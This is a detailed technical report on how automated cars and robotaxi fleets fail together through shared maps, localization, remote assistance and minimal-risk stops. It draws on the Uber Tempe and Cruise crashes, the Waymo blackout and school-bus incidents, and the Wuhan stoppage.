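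A car that detected every change to the road could stop relying on an outdated map in time, but detection is still poor. *RTMap* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a camera-based system on real roads where crosswalks had appeared or disappeared. The system correctly classified 48.9% of the changed cases and 66.0% of the unchanged ones. The average, 57.4%, is better than an earlier method's 54.1% but not far above the 50% expected from guessing. If only one place in 18,000 had changed, a detector with these error rates would raise about 12,500 false alarms for each real change it found. A fleet can filter out false alarms by combining observations from many passes, but the first car to reach a changed place has only its own observations.

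Outdated map elements also shift the position estimate. In the same study, the average sideways error was 12.5 centimetres when the system filtered them out and 16.3 when it didn't. Even with the filter, one estimate in ten was off by more than 25 centimetres, which exceeds the tolerance that Cheng and colleagues set for their trucks.

Cheng and colleagues chose 23 difficult motorway recordings to test how roadworks, mowing and large trucks affect lidar localization. The open-source driving systems Apollo and Autoware failed in 11 and four of them respectively, while Bot Auto's system failed in none. Repaving mostly caused errors in software that relied on surface markings, while mowing, which can lower the apparent ground by a metre, mostly caused errors in software that relied on shape. Bot Auto's system uses both, so one can correct the other. The result is encouraging, but the company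 tested its own design on recordings it had selected. It also treats simultaneous changes to markings and shape as out of scope, though a major road-widening project could easily cause them.

Even a map updated daily may be too old to show temporary roadworks. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six occasions in April 2026 when robotaxis in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into motorway construction zones. In May, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo doesn't name the map as a cause, but the Phoenix zones were planned, so information about them existed before the cars arrived. Waymo's remedy includes new software and better ways of identifying planned zones.

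### Tunnels, bridges and false satellite signals

Different localization methods often fail in different places. *GLIO2* (2026) compares satellite positioning with lidar matching on drives in Hong Kong. Satellite positioning deteriorated between tall buildings, which reflect the signals. Lidar matching deteriorated on a long, straight bridge, where the view hardly changes as the car moves, but satellite reception was good there because the sky was open. A car that uses both has useful redundancy on these two roads.

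A tunnel can defeat both methods at once. It blocks satellite signals, and Schichler and Festlo (2025) observe in *Thermal-LiDAR Fusion for Robust Tunnel Localization in GNSS-Denied and Low-Visibility Conditions* that its featureless walls also degrade standard localization methods. The car then has to rely largely on dead reckoning. In *Route-Constrained Robust Fusion Estimation for MEMS/GNSS Integrated Navigation of Unmanned Ground Vehicles*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how far dead reckoning can drift in a long spiral tunnel in Hebei, China. In the longest test, the estimated position was an average of 143 metres from the route and a maximum of 386 metres from it.

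The researchers then matched the shape of the recent dead-reckoned path to the route on the map to correct the position. This reduced the largest deviation to 22.7 metres and the average to 0.7 metres. Some of that improvement was inevitable, because a method that pulls the estimate towards the mapped route will bring it closer to that route. Cui and colleagues had no independent record of the car's true position, and they warn that the method becomes less reliable if the mapped route is a metre or more from the lane the car is in. The method reduces the car's dependence on satellites by making it rely more on the map.

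Radar offers a more diverse backup. *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (2026) describes a system that switches to radar and inertial sensors when dense smoke in a tunnel degrades the lidar. The system kept producing a position in the experiments, but its accuracy still needs checking against an independent reference.

Deliberate interference is harder to judge. A jammer drowns out the satellite signals, so the receiver usually loses its fix and the car can react. A spoofer transmits imitation signals that make the receiver calculate a plausible but false position. If that position drifts sideways by 5 centimetres per second, it reaches the half-metre offset in the example after ten seconds, and a check for sudden jumps will probably miss the drift. Cheng and colleagues mention interference as a cause of satellite outages but don't measure its effect. Their trucks use satellite positioning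 only at start-up because coverage is unreliable. This largely protects a moving truck from jammers and spoofers but also leaves it without an independent check on its lidar matching.

### Driving with and without a stored map

Supporters of stored maps see them as an extra source of information that lorries and snow cannot block. Du and colleagues, who work at Alibaba's logistics company, argue that maps built from many drives extend a car's view and fill in what traffic hides. They believe this raises automation to Level 4, while a car on an unmapped road gets basic functions such as lane centring and emergency braking.

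*ReSMap* (2026) supports adding an extra source. It draws a map of the road from camera images and a satellite photograph. With all seven cameras blanked out, it scored 46.9 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 0.2 for a system that used only cameras. The photographs were taken several years before or after the drives. A photograph that old can't show a lane that moved last week, so a car that has lost its cameras should use the layout only to stop.

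Developers who don't use a stored map have the car build one from its sensors as it drives. *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025) justifies this on practical grounds, because HD maps are expensive to make and nobody can yet reliably detect every local change. Peng (2025), in *Uni-PrevPredMap*, adds that even a well-maintained map can be wrong at any moment because of late updates, gaps in coverage or uncertainty about the car's position.

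*AMap* (2025) shows a case in which live mapping software failed to draw a ramp ahead and the car planned a dangerous path straight on. The car also builds a live map with the same sensors it uses to detect obstacles, so a blinded camera can make it miss both the lane and a pedestrian in it.

| Event | Both channels use a stored map | Both channels build a live map |
|---|---|---|
| Crews move a lane overnight | Both may follow the old lane | Both can detect the new one |
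| The position estimate is half a metre off | Both misplace the lane | Little effect on lane keeping |
| The company releases a faulty map | Both receive the error | No effect |
| Snow covers the lane lines | Both still have the layout | Both may lose the lane |
| A lorry hides a ramp | Both expect the ramp | Both may miss it |

The disagreement is largely about whether a car can detect errors in its map in time. If it could do this reliably, an extra map would rarely do harm. At present, the harm from a wrong map depends heavily on how engineers train the software. *NavMapFusion* performed worse than it did with no map when more than 70% of the lines were missing from its navigation map. Randomly removing 10% of the lines during training made it more robust and only slightly reduced its accuracy when the map was complete.

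It also matters whether the car can drive without the map. Cheng and colleagues call reliable mapping a "critical prerequisite" for localization on motorways. That is reasonable for their trucks, but two channels built this way would share a part that neither could drive without. The example car could instead use the stored map in channel B and a live map in channel A. The channels would then disagree when a lane had moved, and the car could at least slow down. However, they would also disagree whenever channel A misread a faded line.

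### Checks for the assessor

A developer should show on a test track, with the final software, that each channel can bring the car to a safe stop when it has no map, a wrong map or a wrong position. The developer should disconnect the other channel during these tests so that it can't help.

- For the missing map, engineers can delete it while the car is moving through a bend. The remaining channel should keep to its lane and stop, using only what its sensors detect.
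- For the wrong map, they can shift a lane by half a metre, remove a crosswalk, or delete the hard road edge beside a pole. Both channels should get the same faulty map, as they would after a bad release.
- For the wrong position, they can add a sideways error that grows by a few centimetres per second, and record how large it gets before the car reacts. A sudden jump of ten metres is a much easier test.
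- At a tunnel exit, they can feed the car a false satellite position. *Beyond Dead Reckoning* (2026) recommends this test, along with outdated maps and camera blackouts, and asks whether the system detects each failure or hides it.

The assessor should also ask how the developer measured the accuracy of its localization. Cheng and colleagues calculate the true position for their tests by aligning lidar data with the map, which is a sensible way to test the matching software. But if the map is off by half a metre, the reference is off by the same amount, and the measured error can still be close to zero. Detecting such an error requires surveyed points on the road that were not used to make the map.

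## Safety drivers and remote operators as backups

An automated car affects how well its human backup can do the job, even though a person doesn't use the car's map, training data or chips and so looks more independent than any second computer. The backup may be a safety driver, who sits at the wheel of a test car and takes over when the automated system makes a mistake. It may also be a remote assistant, who responds to requests for guidance from a car with nobody at the wheel and may work thousands of kilometres away.

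### How the machine affects its human backup

People tend to watch an automated system less closely the better it works, an effect known as automation complacency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 crash report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, reviews the research. Experimenters have found complacency in simulated industrial monitoring and in air traffic control, and investigators have found it in aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. People are more likely to miss a failure when the system rarely fails. The effect is weaker in simple tasks, but watching city traffic for a machine's mistakes is complex.

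A safety driver's miss rate can rise as the system's mistakes become rarer, so a developer can't measure it once and keep using the same figure. Suppose a test car makes a dangerous mistake once in 100 hours and its driver catches 95% of them, so that one gets through every 2,000 hours. Engineers then make the system a hundred times better. The driver now sees a mistake once in 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work, and catches only half of them. One gets through every 20,000 hours, which makes the car with its driver only ten times safer. The developer would have expected 200,000 hours if the driver still caught 95%. These numbers are invented, and developers can't get real ones for a car from experiments on industrial monitoring and air traffic control.

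How much time a person has to react also depends on the car. If the car recognises a danger late or not at all, a driver who is looking away gets a late alert or none, as in the Tesla crashes in poor visibility.

A safety driver can at least see the road through the windscreen, but a remote assistant relies on the car's own cameras and responds to requests from its software. Dirt on a lens can therefore mislead both the assistant and the software, and nothing prompts a request for help when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong interpretation.

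### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber had fitted its own driving system, with one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, to a Volvo XC90. The road was dry and had street lighting, and the system reported no sensor faults. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, as NTSB reconstructed from the car's data:

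| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
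| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. As in the Cruise bus collision, the mistake was in processing that all the sensors shared.

The software planned to steer around the woman 1.5 seconds before impact. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer steer around her, and avoiding her required braking harder than the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared. The software then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had designed this pause to prevent violent braking for false alarms and to let the safety driver take over, but the car did not alert the driver when the pause began. When it ended, the car still could not avoid a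 collision within its braking limits, so the software planned only a gradual slowdown and sounded an alert. The car hit the woman 0.2 seconds later at 39 mph.

Removing the pause alone would have achieved little. Uber also limited the rate at which braking could increase to 5 metres per second cubed, so the car took 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. Based on the recorded speeds, a car that started braking 1.2 seconds before the impact would still have hit the pedestrian at roughly 35 mph. Uber later raised the limit to 20 metres per second cubed, which would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 23 mph.

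The safety driver's phone was streaming a television show. She had spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards it, once for 26.5 seconds. Her last glance down began six seconds before the impact and lasted five seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding in time to prevent the crash. In a police test at the scene, an officer driving at 5 mph could see a similarly dressed colleague with a bicycle from 194 metres away, but the officer knew what to look for.

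An earlier alert might have worked. Nineteen minutes before the crash, the driver took control three seconds after the system warned her that it was disengaging.

The Uber safety driver had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, and Uber's test fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. The NTSB calls her prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency. But she was also deliberately breaking the rules by watching a show at the wheel, so the crash is weaker evidence of how well a conscientious but bored driver would have done.

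### Four decisions that relied on the driver

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber's installation switched off whenever its system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake unit had no way to prioritise between the systems' commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car's braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, and the car was travelling at about 43 mph, the upper limit for the system's pedestrian function. But in a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, the standard car also either avoided a dummy or slowed down significantly.

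The switched-off brakes were one of several safeguards that Uber had weakened:

| Safeguard | What Uber did | What was left to prevent a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo's warning and automatic braking | Switched them off during automated driving | Uber's own braking and the safety driver |
| Uber's emergency braking | Paused it for a second, and ruled out hard braking that would only soften a crash | The safety driver |
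| A second person in the car | Removed this person about five months earlier, when a tablet made note-taking easier | The safety driver, who now also took the notes |
| Supervision of safety drivers | Rarely reviewed the video from inside the car | The phone ban, and drivers who reported themselves or each other |

Most of these decisions had a reasonable explanation, but all of them increased the reliance on one person's attention. They also interacted, because removing the second person weakened the reporting system that supervisors depended on. A colleague in the passenger seat would probably have noticed the driver watching a television show. Uber had reason to doubt the reporting system, because it had caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule in the eleven months to February 2018.

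The NTSB names the driver's inattention as the probable cause and lists Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. The contributing factors are more useful for judging redundancy. A diagram of the car could have shown Uber's braking, Volvo's braking and a human as three layers, but one was off and another relied on the human to intervene. An assessor can find this pattern by listing each safeguard with what its designers expect to happen if it fails. If "the driver intervenes" appears in most entries, driver inattention should be listed as a shared cause of failure.

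Uber resumed testing nine months later with Volvo's braking active. It had resolved the incompatibility by moving its own radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which braking command takes priority. It also put a second person back in the car and installed a camera that alerts the driver and sends the supervisor a report when the driver looks away for several seconds.

### The San Francisco blackout

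A robotaxi with no driver on board can send a help request only over a network. On an ordinary day, only a few cars need help at the same time.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote assistance agent for confirmation before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The outage also caused a spike in confirmation requests, which created a backlog and delayed the answers.

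According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, the first traffic signals failed at about noon, and its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation began to rise well above their usual volume. A car that has asked for confirmation waits until an agent answers, so some cars stood at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

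Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. Some of these had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In its summary of a later hearing, SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, mistakenly describes the stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. In more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, so somebody had to retrieve it in at most 63. SFCTA's summary reports at least 63 retrievals.

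*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account. A stationary Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, so stopping new trips didn't clear the streets quickly. The agency cautions that its records can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

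The blackout also cut power to Waymo's own facilities, so the company began recalling cars at about 3 p.m. SFCTA reports that, at the hearing, Waymo attributed slow answers on the hotline firefighters use when a car doesn't move to the same surge in requests. The hotline became overloaded just as more cars were standing still.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated-vehicle safety, called the event an "operational management failure", according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. That fits Waymo's explanation that the cars could handle a dark signal but were held up by the confirmation step. Stanford CIS adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that an assistance system that treats each car separately may struggle when one has to move before the next can.

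### Seventy assistants and 800 cars

Waymo has about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco's report on the hearing. The article does not say whether they all work at the same time, and SFCTA says Waymo declined to disclose the ratio of operators to cars.

If 70 remote assistants spend 30 seconds on each request, they can answer 140 requests a minute. A fleet of 800 cars that each request help once every 20 minutes sends 40 requests a minute, so about 50 of the assistants are free at any moment. If each car starts requesting help every two minutes, the fleet sends 400 requests a minute, and a queue forms.

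The queue doesn't grow for ever, because a waiting car sends no new requests. Suppose each car drives for Z minutes after an answer before it asks again, and then waits R minutes for the next answer. When every assistant is busy and the fleet of N cars gets X answers a minute, the numbers settle at

N = X × (Z + R), so R = N/X − Z

If 800 cars each drive for two minutes between requests and remote operators answer 140 requests a minute, the average response time R is 800/140 − 2, or about 3.7 minutes. About 520 of the 800 cars are then stationary at any moment.

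| Situation | Wait for an answer, including the 30 or 60 seconds of handling | Cars stationary at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| Normal day: 70 assistants, a request after every 20 minutes of driving | 0.5 minutes | 20 |
| Blackout: a request after every 2 minutes | 3.7 minutes | 520 |
| Blackout, with only 35 assistants on duty | 9.4 minutes | 660 |
| Blackout, with 70 assistants who need 60 seconds per request | 9.4 minutes | 660 |
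| Blackout, with 200 assistants | 0.5 minutes | 160 |
| Blackout, with 70 assistants and a request after every 6 minutes | 0.5 minutes | 60 |

Overload starts when the driving time between requests falls below about 5.2 minutes, and the wait then rises quickly. Records from normal days don't show this problem, just as recordings from clear days don't show joint failures in fog.

Reducing the number of requests that cars send to remote operators helps more than nearly tripling the staff. Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives its cars more context and reduces their requests, and an internal alert warns staff when requests about dead signals suddenly increase. However, the cars then cross more junctions without remote help, so the developer needs evidence that they can do this safely enough.

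The example also suggests that San Francisco had far less help available than 70 assistants could provide. Even if all 7,000 crossings had required an answer, 70 assistants taking 30 seconds per request could have handled them in 50 minutes, and the crossings took place over several hours. Perhaps only a fraction of the 70 were on duty or free to help San Francisco, each request took much longer than 30 seconds, or the congestion produced many other questions. The ratio that Waymo declined to disclose would help show which explanation is right.

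### A wrong answer about a school bus

A remote assistant can answer promptly and still be wrong. On 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that a Waymo robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop for it. According to NTSB's preliminary account, the robotaxi sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and another vehicle then drove past the bus. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the robotaxi passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

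The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports a second case two days later, involving a bus on a special-needs route. Again the robotaxi stopped, other vehicles passed, the robotaxi sent the agent the same question, and the agent answered no. In both cases, the other traffic may have led the agent to think the road was open, but that is a guess.

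In these two cases, the car had already acted correctly and the human backup reversed its decision. There was still some reason to ask a human about school buses, because the cars' own judgement had also been unreliable. Waymo had recalled them in December, after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year.

The effect on safety depends on how the car uses the remote agent's answer. Suppose a car requests help at one in ten stopped school buses, and agents wrongly clear it to pass in one of every 100 answers. If the car always follows the answer, these errors alone cause one illegal pass per 1,000 buses, however good the car's own perception becomes. If the car moved only when the agent cleared it and its own cameras detected neither flashing lights nor a stop arm, both would have to be wrong for an illegal pass to occur. But the car would also get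 stuck more often, for example behind a broken-down bus with a jammed stop arm, and each such case would add to the agents' queue.

### Whether assistance counts as a safety layer

Robotaxi companies can reply that remote assistance is only advice. The car typically proceeds once it has that advice, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), but on this view the car remains responsible for avoiding collisions, so a late answer delays it without making it less safe. Waymo argues similarly in its filing that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission needs to address in that proceeding.

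The reply is partly right, because a car that waits at a dark junction is less likely to hit anyone than one that guesses. But according to the same filing, a car may ask an agent to verify "that it is safe and appropriate to proceed", which is a safety check in the ordinary sense. In Austin, the agent's answer caused a correctly stopped car to start moving. In San Francisco, waiting may have been safe for each car by itself, but it put a patient expecting an ambulance at risk.

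Regulators and politicians have started to treat remote assistance as a safety issue. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues that the outage shows the need to regulate how robotaxi operators use remote assistance. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has raised concerns about it.

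A developer can treat remote assistance as advice only or claim credit for it in the safety case, but each position needs different evidence. If assistance is only advice, the developer should claim no credit for it and show that the car stays safe when the answer is wrong or never comes. Engineers can test this by giving a car false answers on a closed track, and by cutting off all answers while it waits at a dark junction. If the developer does claim credit, it needs the agents' error rate and their response time under the heaviest demand. It can estimate the error rate by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into the agents' normal work. It can measure the response time by having several hundred simulated cars request help at once, with the usual number of agents on duty.

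Neither position helps the example car if it sends its question from the middle of a junction. It should send the question earlier, while it can still wait out of the way of traffic, and it should find a place to wait without human help.

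## Safe stops that share the fault, and fleets that fail at once

An automated car that can't continue, and can't count on human help, has to bring itself to a safe stop, called a minimal risk maneuver. The maneuver may rely on the same mistaken picture of the road that caused the trouble, and hundreds of identical cars may perform it at the same moment. A safety case for one car that treats the maneuver as the last layer of protection doesn't cover either problem.

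### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman on a crosswalk in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Cruise (2024) published a partly redacted analysis of the crash that it had commissioned from Exponent, an engineering consultancy. The times are relative to the robotaxi's impact:

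| Seconds | On the road | In the robotaxi's software |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | The woman crosses the robotaxi's lane against a "Do Not Walk" signal | Predicts that she will be clear in time, and speeds up |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph | Predicts no conflict with the robotaxi's own path |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane | Tracks her only intermittently |
| −0.25 | | Detects occupied space ahead, brakes and steers right |
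| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph and then runs over her | Registers a side collision |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop | Rejects this as a place to stop |
| 1.83 | It pulls forward, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph | Carries out a pull-over |
| 5.8 | | Registers a mismatch between the wheels and starts to stop |
| 8.8 | It stops for good | |

Cruise had programmed an emergency stop for the most serious collisions and a pull-over to the outermost lane for some milder ones. The choice depended partly on what the car had hit and where. Uncertainty about what it had hit did not affect the choice, because the software treated everything except vehicles and other large objects as a person. The software determined the location of the impact from the object's tracked position just before it. The lidar sensors could then detect only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards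 the next lane, so the software located her beside the car and chose the pull-over.

The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, so even a pull-over should have left it in place. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software didn't treat the position as a valid place to stop. The car set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. A second computer running the same software would therefore have done the same. When the vehicle pulled over, it used the tracking system that had already lost the woman to locate her, and the map to choose where to stop.

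The woman's body held back the car's movement, so the left rear wheel turned by a different amount from the others. A monitor for vehicle malfunctions registered the mismatch and stopped the car as it dragged her. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. The software never detected that somebody was underneath, although a side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time.

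Exponent worked for Cruise, and Stanford CIS describes it as a firm known for working with defendants. Koopman advises readers to assume that the published material presents Cruise as favorably as possible. Even so, Exponent's analysis of the pull-over concludes that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

Exponent's account of the first impact is more open to doubt. It concludes that the robotaxi might have been unable to avoid the woman even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision, 2.9 seconds before the impact. Yet it also calculates that a brake command sent 0.78 seconds before the impact would have let the robotaxi avoid her entirely. The robotaxi sent its command about half a second later than that.

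### When a car should stay where it is

Koopman recommends that after a collision, a car stay still until the position of every vulnerable person is known, including anyone under it, and that it wait briefly for remote assistance. Cruise's remote staff connected within about five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. According to interview notes, two of them said that one could "see and hear bumps" as the car moved, but the investigators couldn't interview them to confirm this. A ten-second pause might have prevented the dragging.

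Robotaxis had repeatedly blocked traffic in San Francisco, and Koopman suggests that public criticism may have encouraged a design that cleared the lane quickly. That is a guess about Cruise's motives, but stopping in place does conflict with keeping traffic moving. A car that stays put after every scraped mirror will block many lanes for no benefit.

In the example car, a second channel may not resolve the conflict. The car's body can hide a person beside the bumper from both channels, and both use the same map. A camera under the car would provide separate evidence. A simpler measure is to keep the car still whenever it may have hit somebody, until a human has checked. This rule doesn't depend on the person's position, and it would have worked in San Francisco even though the position and the map were wrong. The car must also follow the rule when the remote staff don't answer, so it will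 sometimes stand in traffic for a long time.

Every car that ran Cruise's driverless software had the defect. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) covers 950 driving systems, estimates that 100% of them had the defect, and gives production dates going back two years. According to the report, the problem could occur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. Such collisions are rare enough to explain why the defect went unnoticed. Cruise developed an update that would have kept the car stationary.

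Koopman criticises Cruise for keeping the rest of its fleet on the road after the crash. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet two days later. By the time NHTSA closed its investigation, Cruise had ceased operations, according to the agency's *ODI Resume* (2025).

### The Wuhan stoppage

Cruise's 950 systems shared a defect, but only one of them encountered the situation that exposed it. In Wuhan, many cars stopped on the same evening, 31 March 2026. They were robotaxis of Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, and they stopped in the middle of roads and couldn't move.

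Police blamed the stoppage on a "system failure" and said passengers had got out safely and nobody was hurt, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. A traffic officer put the number of cars at 100 or more. The doors opened, but some passengers hesitated to get out in heavy traffic and called the police. Apollo Go has more than 1,000 driverless cars in Wuhan, according to Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, so up to about a tenth of them may have stopped.

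凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary published a hundred days after the event, gives a more specific cause. It reports that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered their "minimal risk strategy" and made them stop where they were. The article gives no source for this. Six days later, 김 (2026), in *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태*, still described the police finding of a system fault as provisional, so the lost connection remains unconfirmed as the cause.

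If the report is right, the cars stopped as their designers intended when they lost the link, and the stops created the danger. The commentary mentions several rear-end collisions and a passenger stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours, and says the SOS buttons and the phones on the rear screens didn't bring effective help. If those calls depended on the same cloud platform as the car's guidance, one fault could have disabled the guidance and kept the passenger from reporting it, but the article doesn't establish this.

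If losing the link makes a car stop, the reported cause also doesn't explain why most of the fleet apparently didn't stop. Many cars may have been parked, or the fault may have affected only some servers or districts. A fault confined to some servers would mean that a partition had limited the damage.

Apollo Go's customer service confirmed on 1 April that the service was suspended throughout Wuhan. On 9 July, 凤凰网科技 described most of the cars as still parked under covers. On 15 July, 김 reported that Baidu was resuming service in stages. On 23 July, San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, reported that robotaxis were authorised again in China after a suspension of several months. None of these reports gives the date when the Wuhan cars started carrying passengers again.

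On 16 June, drafters completed a mandatory Chinese standard on the safety of automated driving systems and prepared it for approval. According to the Chinese commentary, if a car's communications are unstable or its remote assistance fails, the car must carry out a reasonable control strategy with its own local systems and may not leave the problem to remote assistance.

Whether the Wuhan cars complied depends on how strictly "reasonable" is read. A car that brakes to a halt in its lane also uses only local systems, so a lenient reading might allow it. A stricter reading would require a car on an elevated road to drive to the next exit and park.

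### A stop every ten hours, or a thousand at once

A stop that is safe for one car can endanger a city's traffic when dozens of cars make it together, as 김 reports from Chinese media coverage. The failure rate of a single car doesn't reveal this risk. Suppose that a city has 1,000 robotaxis in continuous service, and that each has to stop and wait for a recovery crew once in 10,000 hours. If the stops are independent, the city gets one every 10 hours:

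1,000 cars × 1/10,000 stops per hour = 0.1 stops per hour

Now suppose that every stop comes from a shared trigger, such as a cloud failure, that occurs once in 10,000 hours. Each car still stops once in 10,000 hours, and the city still averages 0.1 stops per hour, but all 1,000 cars now stop at the same time.

The difference lies in how long the cars block the road. Suppose that the company has 20 crews and that each needs half an hour per car. A crew can deal with a single stop straight away. After a stop of the whole fleet, each crew has 50 cars to clear, so the last one waits 25 hours and the average one almost 13. The beta factor, used earlier for failures that hit both channels of one car, can also describe the share of a car's stops that hit the whole fleet:

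| Share of stops with a fleet-wide cause | Single stops | Fleet-wide stops | Total time that cars block the road, per 100,000 hours of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every 10 hours | Never | 5,000 hours |
| 1% | Every 10 hours | Every 114 years | 6,225 hours |
| 10% | Every 11 hours | Every 11 years | 17,250 hours |
| 100% | Never | Every 14 months | 127,500 hours |

A company in the third row could run for several years, record about 800 single stops a year, and reasonably describe them as minor. Most of the harm would come from a fleet-wide stop, which it hasn't had yet. If the fleet grows to 2,000 cars with the same 20 crews, single stops become twice as frequent, but a fleet-wide stop blocks the road for four times as many hours.

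### One truck and one traffic jam

Cars can also fail together without a network fault. On 11 December 2023, a Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that another vehicle was towing backwards at an angle. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*, the towing vehicle was improperly driving straight along a shared turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the travel lane. A few minutes later, a second Waymo robotaxi hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was minor.

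NHTSA (2024) describes the defect as software that may wrongly predict how a towed vehicle will move, and lists 444 affected systems. Two cars with the same software were likely to make the same prediction from the odd angle, whereas two human drivers might well have judged it differently. The first collision should therefore have raised the expected risk for every Waymo car about to meet that truck.

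A crowd was the shared trigger in San Francisco, where Waymo cars got stuck in holiday traffic after the fireworks on the Fourth of July weekend in 2026, apparently ran out of battery and stopped in the road. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, bases this account on news reports and social-media posts, and writes that staff and the fire department needed several hours to remove the cars.

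A fleet can fail at once even if no car has a defect. Suppose a robotaxi goes to charge when it has 10 kilowatt-hours left, and its computers, sensors and air conditioning draw 3 kilowatts while it stands still. It can wait a little over three hours. That is enough on a normal day, when cars run low at different times and a charger is a short drive away, but a four-hour jam would empty every car that entered it with less than 12 kilowatt-hours. An empty car can't perform a minimal risk maneuver, so cars should leave the road while they still have enough charge to park.

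### Which remedies work against which trigger

**Staged updates** limit the damage from a bad release. If an update makes each car stop once in 1,000 hours, and 50 cars run it for two days first, the company has a 91% chance of seeing at least one stop before the other 950 cars get it. But the trial will miss a defect if nothing triggers it during those two days. Cruise's defect needed a person lying in front of the car, and a fault in handling a lost network shows up only when the network is lost. Starting in one city has the same weakness. Waymo has cars in 15 US cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), and a trial in dry Phoenix would reveal little about how an update handles snow.

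Staging also delays repairs for some cars. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) reports that the company updated its fleet between 20 December and 12 January, after the pickup collisions. Some cars may therefore have kept the old software for a month. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a similar rollout, from 5 to 17 November 2025, of a correction to the cars' behavior around stopped school buses. Police citations linked to the fault continued until 14 November. A company can reasonably release a new feature slowly and a tested repair quickly, or restrict the cars still waiting for the repair.

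Changes to the cloud platform also need to be rolled out in stages. If the company updates 50 cars at a time but changes a setting on the server that all 1,000 use, the server change is the greater risk because it can affect every car at once.

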